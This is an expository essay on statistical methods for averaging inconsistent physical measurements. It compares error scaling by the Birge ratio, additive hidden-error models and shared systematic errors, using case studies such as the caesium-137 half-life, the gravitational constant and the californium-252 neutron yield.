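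Birch and Singh introduced the expected value method in *Method of Best Representation for Averages in Data Evaluation* (2014). It draws a normal curve for each measurement and averages the curves. Each measurement's weight is proportional to the height of the averaged curve at the measured value, so a result counts for more if it is precise or if others lie close to it. The method leaves the stated errors unchanged and resists outliers. It also gives consistent answers when an evaluator converts the data to a related quantity, such as from a lifetime to a decay strength. Its error is usually larger than the weighted mean's. Singh and Birch list this as a drawback, but add that Birch would call it an advantage because the weighted mean's error is often too small.

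Normalised residuals, Rajeval and the expected value method all give more weight to results that lie near others. This helps when an outlying measurement is wrong but does harm when the majority are wrong, which Taylor found was not uncommon.

### The half-life of caesium-137

Caesium-137 is a good test of these methods because it has many half-life measurements that disagree badly. The measurements Singh and Birch selected have an $R$ of 4.0 and a weighted mean of 10,976.1 days. The mean's external error is 9.5 days, which implies an internal error of only 2.4 days.

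They then applied the other methods to the same data. MacMahon had already done this in *Evaluation of Discrepant Data II* (2008) for the older set of 19 values, where chi-squared per degree of freedom is 18.6. The table gives both sets of results in days. The 2.4 in the Singh and Birch column and the 11 in MacMahon's come from dividing or multiplying by $R$.

| Method | Singh and Birch | MacMahon |
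|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, internal error | 10,976.1 ± 2.4 | 10,988 ± 3 |
| Weighted mean, external error | 10,976.1 ± 9.5 | 10,988 ± 11 |
| Unweighted mean | 10,960 ± 33 | 10,936 ± 75 |
| Weight limited to 50% | 10,976 ± 41 | 10,988 ± 33 |
| Normalised residuals | 10,952.3 ± 7.0 | 10,985 ± 10 |
| Rajeval | 10,957.3 ± 7.3 | 10,971 ± 4 |
| Expected value method | 10,964 ± 71 | – |
| Bootstrap | 10,959 ± 26 | 10,990 ± 26 |
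| Power-moderated mean | 10,959 ± 25 | – |
| Mandel–Paule | 10,959 ± 97 | – |

The bootstrap draws random samples from the published values and averages their medians, ignoring the stated errors. Mandel–Paule adds the same extra error to every measurement. The power-moderated mean builds on Mandel–Paule and gives a result between a weighted and an unweighted mean.

All the values in the Singh and Birch column lie within 24 days of each other, or 0.2 per cent. The errors range from 7 to 97 days, a factor of 14, even excluding the internal error. They are also less stable than the values. When Singh and Birch removed two outliers, the Mandel–Paule value moved by 5 days, while its error fell from 97 to 61 days. The choice of method is therefore irrelevant to someone who needs the half-life to 1 per cent, but it matters to someone who needs a reliable error bar, because almost every row gives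 a different one. The smaller errors cannot all be right, since 24 days is more than three times the error from normalised residuals.

The small error for the Rajeval technique in MacMahon's column is misleading. The technique enlarged the errors of eight measurements but did not change the error of one precise result, the 10,967.8 ± 4.5 days obtained at Chalk River in Canada in 1990. That result therefore has about three-quarters of the total weight, so the average of 10,971 ± 4 days is close to being a single measurement. The normalised residuals technique enlarged the Chalk River error to 8.7 days and gave an average with an error of 10 days.

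Both evaluations required a choice from such a list. MacMahon adopted 10,981 ± 11 days because this interval covers the results of every method except the unweighted mean. But those methods all use the same data, so the spread of their results does not measure how far the data may be from the true value. Singh and Birch rejected the weighted mean and normalised residuals because chi-squared was still too high. They settled on the bootstrap result of 10,959 ± 25 or a power-moderated mean of 10,954 ± 18, and remarked that one might think the expected value method's error too large to recommend. An evaluator who chooses a method because its error looks reasonable is in effect estimating the error by judgement.

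The two columns support Taylor's view that the choice of data matters more than the procedure. Singh and Birch had newer results, including the corrected value from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and selected some data differently. These changes moved the normalised-residuals value by 33 days and the bootstrap value by 31 days, more than the spread between methods within their column.

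A later evaluation for the Decay Data Evaluation Project, another international group, dealt with disagreement mainly by excluding results. In *DDEP evaluation of Cs-137*, Leblond (2024) began with more than 75 publications, discarded private communications and results without a stated error, and kept only one result per author or laboratory. This left 23 values, with a chi-squared per degree of freedom of about 11. Leblond then checked each paper for experimental bias and incomplete error estimates, and kept six of the values.

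These six disagreed as badly as the full set. By my calculation their $R$ is 4.5, mainly because the Chalk River result conflicts with a 1973 mass spectrometry measurement of 11,020.8 ± 4.1 days. Leblond removed the 1973 value. It had the smallest stated error but disagreed with the rest, and its authors had discussed possible contaminants without estimating their effect. It had also been identified as an outlier by its normalised residual, with an $r$ of 10.1 against the limit of 2.8. Leblond then nearly doubled the Chalk River error, judging it implausibly small compared with those of two later experiments. This cut the measurement's weight from 78 per cent to about half.

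The five remaining values have a chi-squared per degree of freedom of about 0.8, and Leblond recommends 10,964 ± 8 days (30.018 ± 0.022 years). The internal error is 6 days, but Leblond applied the minimum rule and raised it to match the enlarged Chalk River error. Keeping all six values and scaling the error would have given 10,992 ± 12 days, which is 28 days higher. If Leblond is right about the 1973 measurement, scaling would have given the wrong value with a larger error.

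The low final chi-squared only weakly supports that judgement, because the 1973 value was removed partly because it disagreed with the other results. Leblond acknowledges that the evaluation involves arbitrary choices based on the evaluator's opinion, and calls for new measurements to make it less dependent on Chalk River.

### Going back to the experimenters

The Heavy Flavor Averaging Group combines measurements of particles containing bottom or charm quarks, and of the tau, a heavier relative of the electron. Its procedures resemble those of the Particle Data Group, which includes some of the group's averages in the *Review*. But Dorigo and Egede (2026), in *Heavy Flavor Averaging Group*, explain that the group does not usually scale the error when chi-squared is too high. Instead, it publishes the p-value and examines the systematic errors with experts from the experiments to understand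 the discrepancy. It keeps the calculated error unless this examination reveals inconsistencies among the measurements.

The group has long held this policy and also set it out in *Averages of b-hadron, c-hadron, and τ-lepton properties as of summer 2016* (2016). The Particle Data Group has kept its scaling rule. *Reviews, Tables & Plots* (Takahashi, 2026) lists the introduction containing that rule as revised for the 2026 edition, but in the same edition Dorigo and Egede still contrast their own practice with the Particle Data Group's scaling.

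The Heavy Flavor group is well placed to investigate disagreements because the experiments themselves appoint its members, and many of those experiments are still running or have active members. Before averaging, the group adjusts results that assumed different values for a shared quantity, which removes one source of disagreement that a scale factor would only hide. The Particle Data Group, by contrast, handles nearly 50,000 measurements from almost 14,000 papers. It consults outside experts, but it could not reopen every old experiment, and it sometimes cannot determine which of several conflicting results is correct.

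### Weighing the two policies

The Particle Data Group's scaling rule makes the error of an average slightly too large, on average, when the stated errors are correct, but largely corrects it when they are all too small. For correct, normally distributed errors, the rule enlarges the error of the average by a mean of 11 per cent for sets of five measurements and 17 per cent for pairs. If the stated errors in a set of five are all half what they should be, the rule multiplies the error of the average by a mean factor of 1.9, close to the required 2.

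Scaling protects less reliably against understated errors when there are very few measurements. If two measurements both have stated errors three times too small, about one time in four they will still agree well enough that no scaling is applied.

Scaling also cannot correct the average when a single measurement is at fault, as the caesium data suggest, but a review can. The reviewer has to find the right fault, however, and expert judgement can fail badly. Martin's guidelines include a review of the half-life of bismuth-207 from around 2010, in which the reviewer sympathised with an earlier decision to rely entirely on NIST's 11,523 ± 15 days and set aside all other studies, several of which had ignored their systematic errors. NIST later discovered that its source holder had moved, the same fault that affected its caesium result, and revised the value to 11,403 ± 61 days, a change of eight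 times the original error.

Nearly all the discarded bismuth results were higher than NIST's, so including them would have moved the average further from the corrected value. But their scatter would also have made the error on the average much larger, which would have served as a warning. Discarding them left only one measurement, so there was no scatter to test.

A review can also make results agree more closely without making their average more accurate. Experimenters and evaluators have more reason to look for mistakes in a result that disagrees with the others than in one that fits, and each correction or removal lowers chi-squared whether or not it improves the average. Evaluators would reduce this risk by setting their criteria before anyone compares the results, although they often learn where to look only from the disagreement.

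The hardest case for the Heavy Flavor group's policy is a very low p-value that the experimenters cannot explain. Among hundreds of averages, a few moderately low p-values will occur by chance, and scaling the errors in those cases would be a mistake. But when chance is an unlikely explanation, something is probably wrong with the data, and the stated errors are unreliable even if no one finds the cause. A careful reader will notice the published p-value, but anyone who copies only the average and its error into another calculation will carry forward an error that is probably too small.

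I think evaluators who can reach the experimenters should use both policies. The review should come first because it can correct the average as well as the error. If significant excess scatter remains, the evaluator should enlarge the error and state the factor so that others can undo the enlargement.

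## Scaling all the errors or adding a hidden component

Multiplying the error of an average by the Birge ratio assumes that every laboratory understated its error by the same factor. But each measurement may contain an extra random error that its stated error omits, and the size of this extra error may be unrelated to the stated one. The two explanations can lead to different averages as well as different errors, because they weight the most precise results differently.

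### Two models of excess scatter

In Birge's model, a measurement $x_i$ of the true value $\mu$ is

$$x_i = \mu + \kappa\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and $\kappa$ is a factor common to all the measurements. The true variance is then $\kappa^2\sigma_i^2$, and $R$ is the usual estimate of $\kappa$. In the additive model,

$$x_i = \mu + \lambda_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

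where $\lambda_i$ is a second random error, independent for each measurement, with standard deviation $\tau$. The true variance is $\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2$. Statisticians call the first a location-scale model and the second a random-effects model. Physicists generally prefer the first and medical researchers the second, according to Bodnar and Eriksson (2021), in *Bayesian model selection*.

*Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) calls the missing error in either model *dark uncertainty*, a term Thompson and Ellison introduced in analytical chemistry.

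Scaling leaves the average unchanged, but the additive model changes the weights to

$$w_i(\tau) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}.$$

A small $\tau$ hardly affects a measurement with a large stated error but can greatly reduce the weight of a precise one. If $\tau$ is much larger than all the stated errors, the weights are nearly equal and the average approaches the unweighted mean.

Erler and Ferro-Hernández (2020), in *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors*, acknowledge that their additive method has this drawback of giving precise experiments less weight. They applied the method to the neutron lifetime, which tends to come out higher in experiments that count decays in a beam than in those that count surviving neutrons in a bottle. The Particle Data Group's scaling gave 879.7 ± 0.8 seconds. The additive method gave a higher value, 880.5 seconds with an error of about 0.9,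 partly because it gave more weight to a high beam result whose error was larger than those of most bottle results.

### Estimating the hidden component

The Mandel–Paule method chooses $\tau$ so that chi-squared, recalculated with the enlarged errors, equals its degrees of freedom:

$$\sum_i \frac{(x_i - \bar{x}_\tau)^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2} = N - 1,$$

where $\bar{x}_\tau$ is the weighted mean with the new weights. The left side falls as $\tau$ grows, so a computer can find the solution by trial. If chi-squared is already below $N-1$ at $\tau = 0$, the estimate is zero.

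The DerSimonian–Laird method, the most common one in medicine, avoids the search. It keeps the original weights $w_i = 1/\sigma_i^2$ and calculates what chi-squared would average if the additive model were true:

$$(N-1) + \tau^2\left(\sum_i w_i - \frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\sum_i w_i}\right).$$

Setting this equal to the observed chi-squared gives

$$\tau^2_{\text{DL}} = \frac{\chi^2 - (N-1)}{\sum_i w_i - \sum_i w_i^2 / \sum_i w_i},$$

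with negative values again replaced by zero.

With only two measurements, the methods give the same $\tau$. For the palladium-100 lifetimes, 9.0 ± 0.4 and 13.3 ± 0.9 picoseconds, it is 2.96 picoseconds, much larger than either stated error. Including it reduces the more precise result's share of the weight from 84 to 52 per cent and moves the average from 9.7 to 11.1 picoseconds, towards the result that Singh and Birch chose to ignore. The error on the average is 2.1 picoseconds, compared with 1.6 from scaling.

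If all the stated errors equal $\sigma$, the choice of model makes no difference. The weighted mean is then the ordinary mean, and the sum of squared distances from it averages $(N-1)(\sigma^2 + \tau^2)$ under the additive model. Dividing by $(N-1)\sigma^2$ gives the average of $R^2$, so

$$R^2 \approx 1 + \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \tau \approx \sigma\sqrt{R^2 - 1}.$$

An $R$ of 1.4 therefore means the hidden error is about as large as the stated one, and an $R$ of 2 means it is 1.7 times as large. When the stated errors are all equal, multiplying them by $R$ has exactly the same effect as adding this $\tau$ in quadrature, so the two models can be told apart only when the stated errors differ.

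### The gravitational constant

The strength of gravity, $G$, is the least precisely known of the common physical constants. Merkatas and colleagues analysed 16 measurements of $G$, with stated errors from 0.00008 to 0.00099 (all values here are in units of $10^{-11}$ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²). Chi-squared is 198 on 15 degrees of freedom, so $R$ is 3.6. The table compares several ways of combining the measurements. The Mandel–Paule row comes from solving the condition above for the 16 published values.

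| Method | $G$ | Error | Factor or $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling by $R$ | 6.67429 | 0.00014 | 3.6 |
| Additive, DerSimonian–Laird | 6.67399 | 0.00025 | 0.00056 |
| Additive, Mandel–Paule | 6.67389 | 0.00026 | 0.00096 |
| Two levels of hidden error | 6.67408 | 0.00024 | 0.0004 and 0.0011 |

(Merkatas and colleagues print a Mandel–Paule $\tau$ of 0.00235, but that value would reduce chi-squared to about 3 instead of 15.)

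The first two averages differ by about twice the scaled error, mostly because of the weights. The two results with the smallest errors, both published in 2018, carry 47 per cent of the weight under scaling but only 17 per cent under the DerSimonian–Laird version of the additive model. The four least precise results contribute almost nothing under scaling, which Merkatas and colleagues regard as a fault.

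They also object that both models enlarge the errors of results close to the average as readily as those of results far from it. Their alternative allows several levels of hidden error and estimates the probability that each measurement belongs to each level. They tested versions with up to 16 levels by checking how well each predicted a measurement left out of the fit. Two levels did best, but the improvement over one level was much smaller than the uncertainty in the prediction scores. They did not include Birge's model in this comparison.

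Bodnar and Eriksson compared the two models on the same 16 values using a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the data. This normally requires assuming a prior distribution for $\kappa$ and $\tau$. To avoid this, they set the priors from two measurements and compared the models on the other 14, and repeated this for all 120 possible pairs. Scaling did better for 107 pairs and the additive model for 13. They concluded that the data support the Birge method, which CODATA uses for $G$.

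The evidence is weaker than this count suggests. The 120 comparisons reuse the same data, and their average on a log scale gives odds of only about 2 to 1 in favour of scaling. In simulations with ten uncorrelated measurements, the procedure selected the right model roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the time. With five, it selected the additive model regardless of which model had produced the data.

Scaling probably did better because the missing error in this data set seems to be larger where the stated error is larger. The five most precise results lie within 0.00030 of each other, which would be unlikely if each had a hidden error of about 0.00096. The other 11 results account for 189 of the 198 units of chi-squared.

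Using scaling when the additive model is true does more harm than the reverse. Bodnar and Eriksson cite earlier simulations in which the additive model gave reliable 95 per cent intervals even for data generated by scaling, whereas scaling gave unreliable intervals for data generated by the additive model. The gravitational data show the same asymmetry. If the additive model were true with a $\tau$ of 0.00096, the scaled average would have a real standard error of about 0.00039, nearly three times the 0.00014 in the table, because two results carry so much of its weight. If scaling were true, the real standard error of the Mandel–Paule average would be only about a quarter larger than calculated.

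### The Planck constant

The Planck constant relates the energy of light to its frequency. Mana, Massa and Predescu (2012), in *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data*, report a chi-squared of 85.69 on 16 degrees of freedom for 17 values, or an $R$ of 2.31. They compared four explanations, which they considered equally probable beforehand:

- All the stated errors are too small by a common factor.
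- Every measurement has an additional error of the same typical size.
- Each stated error is a lower bound, and the true error may exceed it by up to a common factor.
- Each stated error is a lower bound, and one upper limit applies to all the true errors.

The last explanation received a probability of 0.63, the additive model 0.36 and the third explanation 0.007. The common factor received about 0.001, based on the calculated support for each model (the printed probability is ten times smaller, apparently by mistake). These probabilities depend partly on the ranges allowed for $\kappa$ and $\tau$. In a comparison at the best-fitting values, which does not depend on those ranges, the data were about 3,200 times more probable under the additive model than under the common factor.

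The stated errors range from about 0.03 to 1.7 parts per million, and the best-fitting $\tau$ is 0.17. The eight least precise values all lie within 0.7 stated errors of the weighted mean, so their errors already look large enough. Multiplying them by 2.31 would make the fit worse, while adding $\tau$ in quadrature hardly changes them.

However, the values printed in the paper do not reproduce its chi-squared. They give about 26, or an $R$ of 1.3, just inside the 95 per cent limit for 17 measurements. Either the calculation used different inputs or some of the published figures are wrong, so the odds of 3,200 to 1 are not reliable. The pattern among the imprecise results is still evidence against scaling all the errors by a common factor.

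### One bad measurement

A single faulty result can raise $\kappa$ or $\tau$ for all the measurements. The values of $G$ that CODATA considered in 1998 are an extreme case. One very precise measurement, in which physicists later found a large systematic error, lay far from the rest. Trassinelli and Maxton calculate an $R$ of 23.6 for the set. Scaling the errors gives 6.6827 ± 0.0063, while the present recommended value is about 6.6743. The scaled interval was wide enough to give some warning, but the average was much too close to the faulty result.

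Trassinelli and Maxton instead treat each stated error as a lower bound on the true one. They assume no common factor and no common $\tau$. For each measurement they average normal curves over every possible true error $s$ from $\sigma_i$ upwards, giving larger values less weight, in proportion to $1/s$. In the limit where $s$ has no upper bound, the result is proportional to

$$\frac{\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\dfrac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_i}\right)}{x_i - \mu},$$

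where erf, the error function, gives the probability that a normally distributed error lies within a given distance of zero. They multiply these curves together, take the peak as the average and calculate its error from how sharply the product falls on either side.

The method resists outliers because each curve falls slowly, in inverse proportion to the distance from the measurement. A value ten standard errors away is then unlikely but possible, so the other measurements can outweigh an outlier. With a normal curve, such a value is practically impossible, and one precise outlier can pull the average towards itself. For the 1998 data, the method gives 6.6736 ± 0.0008, which agrees with the present value.

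The extra protection makes the error larger when the stated errors are already correct. In a simulation of this case, the method gave an error of 0.047, compared with 0.022 for the ordinary weighted mean. When Trassinelli and Maxton added a precise outlier to these data, scaling gave 1.166 ± 0.054 and their method gave 1.018 ± 0.047, for a true value of 1. The method also doesn't give a usable average when the measurements form two separate groups. For measurements of the proton's radius, the combined curve has two peaks, and Trassinelli and Maxton advise against using any average.

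### Too few measurements to fix the correction

Even without outliers, a set of results may determine $\kappa$ or $\tau$ poorly. For the 16 values of $G$, Merkatas and colleagues find a 95 per cent interval for $\kappa$ of 2.2 to 4.6. Quoting an error multiplied by exactly 3.6 ignores this uncertainty.

A Bayesian version of Birge's method takes it into account. Mana and colleagues show that $R$ is the most probable value of $\kappa$ if all values are equally likely beforehand. Instead of fixing $\kappa$ at its most probable value, an analyst can average over all possible values. Trassinelli and Maxton give the result for a prior proportional to $1/\kappa$, which treats every doubling of $\kappa$ as equally likely:

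$$R_{\text{Bayes}} = \sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N-3}}\;R.$$

The extra factor arises because the true value then follows a Student's $t$ distribution around the weighted mean, with $N-1$ degrees of freedom. This distribution has longer tails than a normal curve. Its standard deviation is the external error multiplied by $\sqrt{(N-1)/(N-3)}$, which is 1.73 for four measurements, 1.41 for five, 1.13 for ten and 1.07 for sixteen. With two or three measurements, the standard deviation is infinite, so the data alone cannot provide a usable standard error under this prior.

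The additive model has the same difficulty. Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026), in *Titanic overconfidence*, compared three methods of measuring the width of lines about 13 nanometres across, similar to those on computer chips. They estimated a $\tau$ of 0.5 nanometres, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.2 to 1.3. The combined width had a 95 per cent uncertainty of ± 0.8 nanometres. This uncertainty was up to five times smaller when they assumed there was no hidden error.

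Dixson and colleagues also warn against enlarging errors only until the results pass a consistency test. Adding 0.25 nanometres in quadrature was enough to make their three results pass, but this is only a quarter of the variance implied by their estimate of $\tau$. For $G$, the same method would give a factor of 2.8 instead of 3.6. CODATA's own rule enlarges the errors too much. It requires every result to lie within two enlarged errors of the average, which takes a factor of 3.9 for these data. Merkatas and colleagues point out that, among 16 consistent results, at least one will lie more than two errors from the average 53 per cent of the time.

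A measurement of radioactive decay shows how an analyst can allow for a poorly determined $\tau$. *Bayesian and Monte Carlo approaches to estimating uncertainty* (Leckenby, Trassinelli and colleagues, 2025) studies the decay of thallium-205 nuclei, stripped of all their electrons, into lead-205. The experimenters stored the nuclei in a ring for up to ten hours and measured how the ratio of lead to thallium grew. Some lead was present from the start, and they could not separately measure how its amount varied between runs.

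The fit to the data had a chi-squared of 303 on 14 degrees of freedom. Multiplying the errors by 4.7 would reduce it to 14. If the errors were correct, though, chi-squared would fall anywhere between 6.6 and 23.7 about 90 per cent of the time (the paper calls this a 95 per cent interval). Reducing it to those limits instead would require factors of 6.8 and 3.6. Leckenby and colleagues see no good reason to prefer 14 to other values in the range.

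They therefore simulated the experiment a million times. In each simulation they:

1. varied the measured quantities within their known errors;
2. drew a target chi-squared at random from the distribution for 14 degrees of freedom;
3. found the additive error that would give this chi-squared;
4. added random errors of that size to the data and fitted the decay rate again.

The spread of the fitted rates then included the uncertainty in the hidden error. The result was $(2.76 \pm 0.28) \times 10^{-8}$ per second. This procedure prevents the final error from depending on a single guess at the hidden error, but it does not determine the hidden error more precisely.

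Adding a hidden error does not protect against outliers. Leckenby and colleagues first excluded one point that lay 6.7 standard errors from the fit, even with the hidden error included. Keeping it would have changed the result to 3.13 ± 0.47. After they added an allowance for random variation in the number of ions, a version of the lower-bound method gave 2.62 ± 0.32 with the outlier included. The allowance explained about a third of the missing variation, so part of what the first analysis had treated as hidden error came from a known source.

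### Choosing between the models

Leckenby and colleagues chose an additive error because the variation in the initial lead should affect every run by about the same amount. The stated errors were much smaller for short storage times than for long ones. Scaling them would have preserved that difference and given too little weight to the long runs, which contain most of the evidence about the decay.

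The main objection to Birge's model is that there is often no reason to expect every stated error to be wrong by the same factor. Trassinelli and Maxton argue that a common factor does not suit averages across laboratories, where each apparatus may have its own faults. Usually nothing would make one laboratory's calibration error three times another's just because its stated error is three times larger. In *Alternative Analyses of Measurements of the Planck Constant*, Toman also proposes replacing the common factor with less restrictive assumptions about why the measurements disagree.

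Scaling all the errors by a common factor makes sense when everyone has made the same proportional mistake in calculating them. Suppose several laboratories count particles that arrive in groups of four but treat every arrival as independent. Their stated errors will all be half the true ones, however long they count, because longer counting reduces both in the same proportion.

Scaling is appropriate if reducing the stated error would reduce the missing error in proportion, and the additive model is appropriate if the missing error would stay the same. When the stated errors cover a wide range, the data can help show which model fits. Under scaling, the scatter should exceed the stated errors by the same factor for precise and imprecise results, whereas under the additive model the excess should appear mainly among the precise ones. When the cause is unknown and there are too few results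 to show such a pattern, the additive model is usually the safer choice because it prevents a few results with very small stated errors from dominating the average.

Benchmark scores can need either correction. If a benchmark contains groups of closely related items and the error bar treats every item as independent, adding more groups of the same kind reduces the stated and true errors by the same factor, so the stated error should be scaled. An unusual prompt format needs an additive component instead, because it may raise or lower a model's score by two points whether the benchmark has 500 items or 5,000.

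## Shared errors that leave the ratio at one

Scaling and the additive model both estimate the missing error from excess scatter. An error that shifts every measurement by the same amount causes no scatter, so neither correction can allow for it. Such a *shared error* arises when laboratories rely on the same method, reference standard or physical constant (or, with benchmark scores, on the same items).

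### Why a shared error cancels

Suppose each measurement is

$$x_i = \mu + \beta + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\beta$ is the same unknown error in all of them, with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, and the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent errors that match the stated $\sigma_i$. The weighted mean is then

$$\bar{x} = \mu + \beta + \bar{\varepsilon}, \qquad \bar{\varepsilon} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \varepsilon_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

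so it contains the whole of $\beta$. The distance of each measurement from the mean is

$$x_i - \bar{x} = \varepsilon_i - \bar{\varepsilon},$$

which does not contain $\beta$ at all. Chi-squared depends only on these distances. It has exactly the value it would have if $\beta$ were zero, and $R$ stays close to one. The variance of the mean, however, is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{mean}} = \sigma_{\text{int}}^2 + \sigma_s^2.$$

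Taking more measurements reduces the independent part of the error in the mean but leaves the shared part unchanged. If each measurement has a stated error of 1 and all of them have a shared error of 0.5, the mean of ten measurements has an internal error of 0.32 and a true error of 0.59. With a hundred measurements, the internal error falls to 0.10, but the true error only falls to 0.51. The internal error is too small by a factor of 1.9 with ten measurements and 5.1 with a hundred, and the Birge ratio does not detect this in either case.

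An analyst who knows $\sigma_s$ can add $\sigma_s^2$ to the variance of the mean after averaging. Capote and Neudecker (2019), in *How accurately we know the standard 252Cf(sf) neutron multiplicity?*, prove that including it from the start gives the same mean and error. Chi-squared is also the same for any assumed $\sigma_s$, so an analyst cannot estimate $\sigma_s$ from the scatter.

The cancellation is exact only if the error is the same size everywhere. If measurement $i$ contains $c_i\beta$ instead of $\beta$, chi-squared rises on average by

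$$\sigma_s^2 \sum_i \frac{(c_i - \bar{c})^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the weighted mean of the $c_i$. A fault that affects some laboratories more than others therefore adds some scatter, but the part they have in common stays hidden. The algebra also assumes that the stated errors leave out the shared error. If each laboratory has already included it, chi-squared averages less than $N-1$, which is the low ratio that correlated measurements produce.

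### Fifteen counts of californium neutrons

Californium-252 is an artificial isotope whose nuclei split spontaneously, each releasing about 3.76 neutrons on average. Physicists use this number as a standard. They mostly measure the neutron yields of other heavy nuclei, including plutonium, as ratios to it, so any error in it passes into those yields.

Capote and Neudecker list fifteen measurements from 1963 to 1985, made by three methods. Neudecker, Carlson and colleagues explain the two main methods in *Templates of expected measurement uncertainties for average prompt and total fission neutron multiplicities* (2023). In the manganese-bath method, the experimenter places the source in a cavity near the centre of a tank of manganese sulphate solution. Manganese nuclei capture neutrons and become radioactive, and their decays give the rate at which the source emits neutrons. Dividing this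 by the fission rate, which the experimenter measures separately, gives the number of neutrons per fission. The experimenter must also correct for neutrons that leak out or are captured by hydrogen or sulphur instead.

The scintillator method doesn't require the total fission rate. A fission detector sits inside a large tank of liquid containing gadolinium or cadmium, and each fission it registers opens a counting window of tens of microseconds. When the gadolinium or cadmium captures a neutron, it emits gamma rays, which make the liquid flash. The experimenter must know what fraction of neutrons the tank detects, and usually estimates it at least partly by simulation. The third method, the boron pile, uses boron to absorb the neutrons.

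The stated errors range from 0.22 to 1.07 per cent. By my calculation from the published values, the weighted means are as follows.

| Method | Measurements | Neutrons per fission | Internal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scintillator | 5 | 3.774 | 0.007 |
| Manganese bath | 8 | 3.760 | 0.006 |
| Boron pile | 2 | 3.747 | 0.014 |
| All | 15 | 3.765 | 0.004 |

Chi-squared for all fifteen measurements is 14.2 on 14 degrees of freedom, which gives an $R$ of 1.01. Consistent measurements would produce a chi-squared at least this high 44 per cent of the time, so the set comfortably passes the test.

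The three method means agree less well. Treated as three measurements, they have a chi-squared of 4.4 on 2 degrees of freedom, and a value at least that large would arise by chance about 11 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of errors specific to each method, but with only three methods the test has little power, and it would miss an error common to all three.

### Raising the error without excess scatter

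The 2006 standard had an error of 0.13 per cent, close to the 0.11 per cent internal error of the fifteen values. In the next standard, published in 2018, the evaluators raised this figure to 0.42 per cent because they suspected that experiments using the same method shared unidentified errors. Nuclear data specialists call these *unrecognised sources of uncertainty*, a term that also covers unexplained errors in single experiments. Capote and Neudecker define the shared kind as the smallest error a method can achieve, no matter how often the measurement is repeated or who repeats it.

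The evaluators estimated the size of the shared error as the standard deviation of the individual measured values. This was 0.4 per cent after they left out two outliers, and would have been 0.6 per cent with all fifteen values. Adding 0.4 per cent in quadrature to 0.13 per cent gives 0.42 per cent.

The Birge test does not support this step. By my calculation, the stated errors alone predict a standard deviation of 0.024 for the fifteen values, and the observed value is 0.023. Independent errors therefore explain all the spread, and an error common to every experiment would not have added to it. The 0.4 per cent is a judgement that the methods could have an undetected error about as large as the typical disagreement between single experiments.

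Capote and Neudecker also argue that the 0.13 per cent band is much narrower than the spread of the measurements and does not overlap the error bar of the most precise one, 3.7831 ± 0.0084, which Spencer and colleagues published in 1982. I don't find this persuasive. The mean of fifteen independent measurements should have a much smaller error than a typical one, and Spencer's result passes the normalised-residuals test, with an $r$ of 2.6 against a limit of 2.7.

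Their better argument is that the way physicists made the measurements makes complete independence implausible, whatever the value of chi-squared. An error of 0.13 per cent is about what one gets if no two experiments share any error. But eight of the experiments used manganese baths, five used scintillators, and all needed the energy spectrum of the emitted neutrons for their corrections.

It is less clear that the shared error should be as large as 0.4 per cent. If each method had its own unrelated 0.4 per cent error, the three errors would partly cancel, and the error of the mean would be just under 0.3 per cent by my calculation. The error of the mean reaches 0.42 per cent only if all three methods have the same error. Capote and Neudecker interpret the 0.4 per cent error as common to all the experiments and describe the estimate as conservative.

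Capote and colleagues instead kept the stated errors fixed and assumed the same correlation between every pair of measurements. The error of the mean rose from 0.11 per cent with no correlation to a maximum of 0.18 per cent at a correlation of about 0.3, then fell to 0.03 per cent as the correlation approached one. It fell because, under this assumption, a shared fault shifts imprecise measurements more than precise ones, so the fit can estimate the fault from the differences between them and correct for it. Capote and colleagues consider a constant correlation physically implausible, but the exercise suggests that correlations among the stated errors could not justify 0.42 per cent, and that some error would have to be missing from those stated.

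The choice has practical consequences. Jezebel is a plutonium assembly that physicists use to check nuclear data against a real chain reaction. They express errors in its calculated neutron multiplication in pcm, or parts per 100,000. *Help needed towards a new 252Cf(sf) nubar evaluation* (Neudecker, 2025) reports that the part of this error that comes from plutonium-239's neutron yield rose from 81 to 241 pcm when the californium standard changed. Neudecker, Carlson and colleagues point out that about 210 pcm separates a controlled critical assembly from an accident that emits lethal radiation. Overstating the error also makes engineers pay for safety margins they don't need.

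### Listing the possible errors

Scatter cannot show how large a shared error is, but an evaluator can try to estimate it from the physics of the measurement, for example with *templates of expected measurement uncertainties*. A template lists the sources of error that experiments of a given type should report, with a typical size for each and an estimate of how strongly it is correlated between experiments. The evaluator checks each publication against the list and fills in whatever is missing. The correlations matter as much as the sizes because they determine which errors shrink when results are averaged.

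Templates can change results considerably. *EXFOR and templates* (Neudecker, 2025) describes a case in which evaluators applied one to measurements of the plutonium-239 fission cross section, which is how readily neutrons split the nucleus. The evaluated values moved by up to 2.5 per cent and their errors grew by 30 per cent.

Capote and colleagues used a related method, *physical uncertainty bounds*, to check the californium standard. They divided each measuring method into its physical steps and listed the errors that could arise in each step. For each error they made a minimum realistic estimate and a conservative one, after allowing for how much repeated measurements would reduce it. In the manganese bath method, for instance, the ratio of hydrogen to manganese in the solution contributes between 0.15 and 0.29 per cent. They then combined the errors within each method and combined the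 three methods, allowing for errors shared by two or all three.

The resulting error was between 0.23 and 0.38 per cent, so the old figure of 0.13 was too small and the new one of 0.42 slightly too large. Three sources of error affect every experiment: the detector's dead time after each count, the neutron energy spectrum, and the scattering or escape of particles. By my calculation from the published sizes, these three add up to between 0.10 and 0.18 per cent, so the old figure for the total error was about as large as the part that averaging could not reduce.

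Both tools depend on expert estimates and cover only errors that somebody has thought of. Capote and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can be used to check whether an error is realistic given the known sources, but not to find unknown sources. An evaluated error below the lower bound is almost certainly too small, but one within the bounds may also be too small.

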